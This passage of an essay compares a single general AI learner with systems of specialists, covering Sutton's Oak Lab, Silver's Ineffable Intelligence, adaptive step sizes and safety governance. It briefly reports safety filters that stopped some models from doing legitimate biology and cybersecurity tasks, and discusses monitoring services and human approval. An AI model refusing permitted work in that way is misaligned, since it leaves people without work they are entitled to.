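Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, has argued for general methods on different grounds. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" describes a pattern he sees throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress slows. Meanwhile computers keep getting cheaper, and a general method that can use more computing power eventually overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, and draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition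 and computer vision.

The falling price of computing partly explains this pattern. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computing after ten years. A method that improves with computing power benefits from that increase, while a rule that an expert wrote into the program works no better than before. Sutton concludes that researchers should build programs that can discover things, instead of programs that contain what people have already discovered.

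Much of the evidence from games and mathematics fits the one-architecture view. Each program in DeepMind's series from AlphaGo to MuZero relied on less human knowledge than the one before. General language models replaced the hand-written geometry program at the mathematics olympiad.

The lesson is less useful when data are scarcer than computing power. Biologists have worked out only a limited number of protein shapes, and AlphaFold used them efficiently with a design that reflects how objects fit together in space. Language data can be limited too, and small models trained on only as many words as a child encounters still fail at the hardest questions.

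Language models are an awkward case for Sutton because they owe their success to general learning with enormous computing power, as he recommends, but learn from human knowledge. According to Sequoia Capital's interview with him, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he thinks they represent about a quarter of intelligence.

### Learning from experience

Two companies are trying to build a general learner that doesn't depend on human text. One is Ineffable Intelligence in London, run by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, a friend of Silver's registered the company in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind. In April investors put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed investment.

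Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that would discover everything, from basic movements to new science, through the consequences of its own actions, without pretraining or imitation. They hope it will rediscover language, mathematics and the laws of physics. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, one of the main investors, so they are promoting the system as much as predicting what it will do.

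The company has not yet published a paper, demonstration or test result. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* estimates that the first result will most likely come around November 2027, with an 80% chance that it comes between April 2027 and September 2029. It gives a 51% chance that this result will involve games or simulated environments and a 15% chance that it will involve mathematics. Another game would add little to what AlphaZero and MuZero have shown. A better test would be learning a skill that has no exact score, such as conversation, without any human examples.

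The company's staff know how hard that is. Kahn reports that three of the new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which needed data from games played by humans.

Sutton, who once taught Silver, founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports his view that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries. GPT-6 Astra failed in the way Sutton describes when it was wrong about its own token limit in Epoch AI's test, but it has also helped prove new results about prime numbers. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning as well as on text, so the models already learn partly from the results of their own attempts.

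Oak Lab also wants a system that never stops learning. Today's models train once, and then their weights stay fixed. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys an old skill. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable".

Part of the proposed cure is to let every weight learn at its own speed. Ordinary gradient descent uses one step size, *η*, for all the weights. When a prediction is wrong, it adjusts all the weights involved, including those attached to inputs that are pure noise. Oak Lab's first research post, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes, builds on an older algorithm of Sutton's called IDBD. For a simple network that adds up weighted inputs, its update is

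*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + *α*ᵢ *δ* *x*ᵢ

where *δ* is the error, *x*ᵢ is the input and *α*ᵢ is the step size for that weight alone. The algorithm raises *α*ᵢ if recent corrections to the weight tend to go in the same direction and lowers it if they cancel out. Suppose that the error is 2 and that two inputs both equal 1, but only one of them helps to predict the answer. With a shared step size of 0.1, both weights change by 0.2. If IDBD has learned step sizes of 0.2 for the useful input and 0.001 for the noise, the weights change by 0.4 and 0.002. In Oak Lab's tests, a version for neural networks found the real pattern where the ordinary method mostly learned noise.

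*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, explains how such an agent would build up more abstract knowledge. It repeats five steps, which a household robot might carry out like this:

1. It forms a feature, such as "the door is open".
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true.
3. It learns a way of behaving that opens the door.
4. It learns to predict where it will be after doing so.
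5. It uses that prediction in planning, so that "open the door" becomes a single step in a longer plan.

The agent would be a single general learner because its many specialised skills would form through experience, without its designers choosing any of them.

Sutton and Silver both want machines to learn from experience, but they seem to disagree about where that experience should come from. Silver's company, Ineffable, plans to train its agent in simulated worlds. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the real world is so much more complicated than any simulator or agent that an agent must keep correcting its approximations.

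Ineffable and Oak Lab also differ in how much hardware they want. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's data centres. Oak Lab's goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, so one megawatt would run 50,000 of them. Nobody has come near this, and so far Oak Lab has published tests of a learning rule, not an agent that can do many jobs.

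### If one learner does most of the work

If a single learner can master most fields, it may develop abilities that nobody was trying to produce. Yudkowsky's remark about biology research implies this, and the experiments on transfer give it some support. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, training on logic improved a small model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Even if the model already knew much of that mathematics, developers who tested only its logic would have missed the improvement. A company that trains such a learner therefore has to test for dangerous skills it never meant to teach.

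Useful and dangerous skills would also be hard to separate. A model that can find a flaw in a program to repair it can find the same flaw for an attacker. Companies try to block harmful requests with filters, but in the GDPx test of professional work, the filters also stopped some models from doing legitimate tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Removing the dangerous knowledge from the weights might be cleaner. Han and colleagues badly damaged a model's formal reasoning while leaving its other abilities almost intact. However, designing a vaccine is much more like designing a pathogen than arithmetic is like grammar, and many weaker neurons help with several abilities. The mixture-of-experts network that Wang and colleagues trained is more promising, because it formed groups of experts for particular subjects that engineers can keep or leave out. Wang and colleagues didn't try to remove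 a dangerous skill this way.

A single method that improves with computing power would also favour the company with the most of it. That company would gain in every field at once, and drug companies and law firms would be less protected by their long experience. Ineffable has given up human data but still depends on Google for hardware. This need for hardware also gives governments something to control. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Yudkowsky has called for international law to ban very large clusters of AI chips.

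If Oak Lab reached its 20-watt goal, the big companies would lose much of that advantage, but limits on chips would also stop working. Hanson's forecast suggests that computing power may concentrate AI in several companies instead of one, as long as ideas leak and researchers change jobs.

### If advanced AI stays in many parts

If advanced AI is made of separate parts, it would reach each field only after somebody builds or trains a system for it. Fields with plentiful data, exact feedback and rich customers would come first. This is close to Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which models improve only where companies pay for the work. Even a general model can develop this way to some extent, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains over its predecessor suggest. Uneven progress gives people more warning, because a dramatic change in programming doesn't mean that medicine will change in the same year.

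Separate services are also easier to test, which is one of the main attractions of Drexler's model. Nobody needs to check whether AlphaZero's chess network can help make a weapon, since it can only output chess moves and an estimate of who will win. Engineers can replace a faulty part without retraining the others. They can also monitor what one service sends to another, and require a person's approval before any service does something with serious consequences.

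These safeguards have limits. Parts that are harmless by themselves may be dangerous in combination, so testing them one at a time isn't enough. Specialists can also be very small. In Badanin's test, a chess network with 9 million weights earned a higher rating than QUEEN, a far larger language model. A hazardous specialist of that size would fit on a phone, and once someone had published it, nobody could withdraw it.

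If some AI services do AI research, as Drexler expects, the whole collection of services could improve as fast as a single AI that redesigns itself. But many owners would share the gains, provided that they kept trading with each other.

### A general model that directs specialists

Many current systems lie between these extremes, such as the general and specialist models that designed proteins together in OpenAI's first experiment. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect such arrangements to go much further. They argue that human-level AI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model, and that people will have to learn to organise and govern them. Genewein also lists better coordination as one route to superintelligence.

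Some of these societies have less variety than their size suggests. The copies of Claude that rewrote Bun shared the same weights, so swapping one copy for another would not have removed a fault in those weights. Similarly, KataGo's weakness to ring attacks may have lasted because it practised mostly against copies of itself. Reviewer models from different companies would probably catch more mistakes, though they too have learned from much of the same text.

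In a mixed system, power would probably be divided unevenly. Many companies and universities can build a specialist, but only a few can afford to train a leading general model, and those few can decide which specialists their model works with.

A mixed system also gives its owners two ways to prevent harm, since they can restrict both what the general model does and which specialists it can use. For example, a company could offer its general model to everyone but reserve the protein-design tool for approved laboratories. This restriction works only while the general model can't do the specialist's job itself. One of OpenAI's internal general models has already beaten RFdiffusion, a specialist, in a computer test of protein design. In olympiad mathematics, general models overtook the specialist systems in about a year, so withholding a specialist may not offer protection for long.
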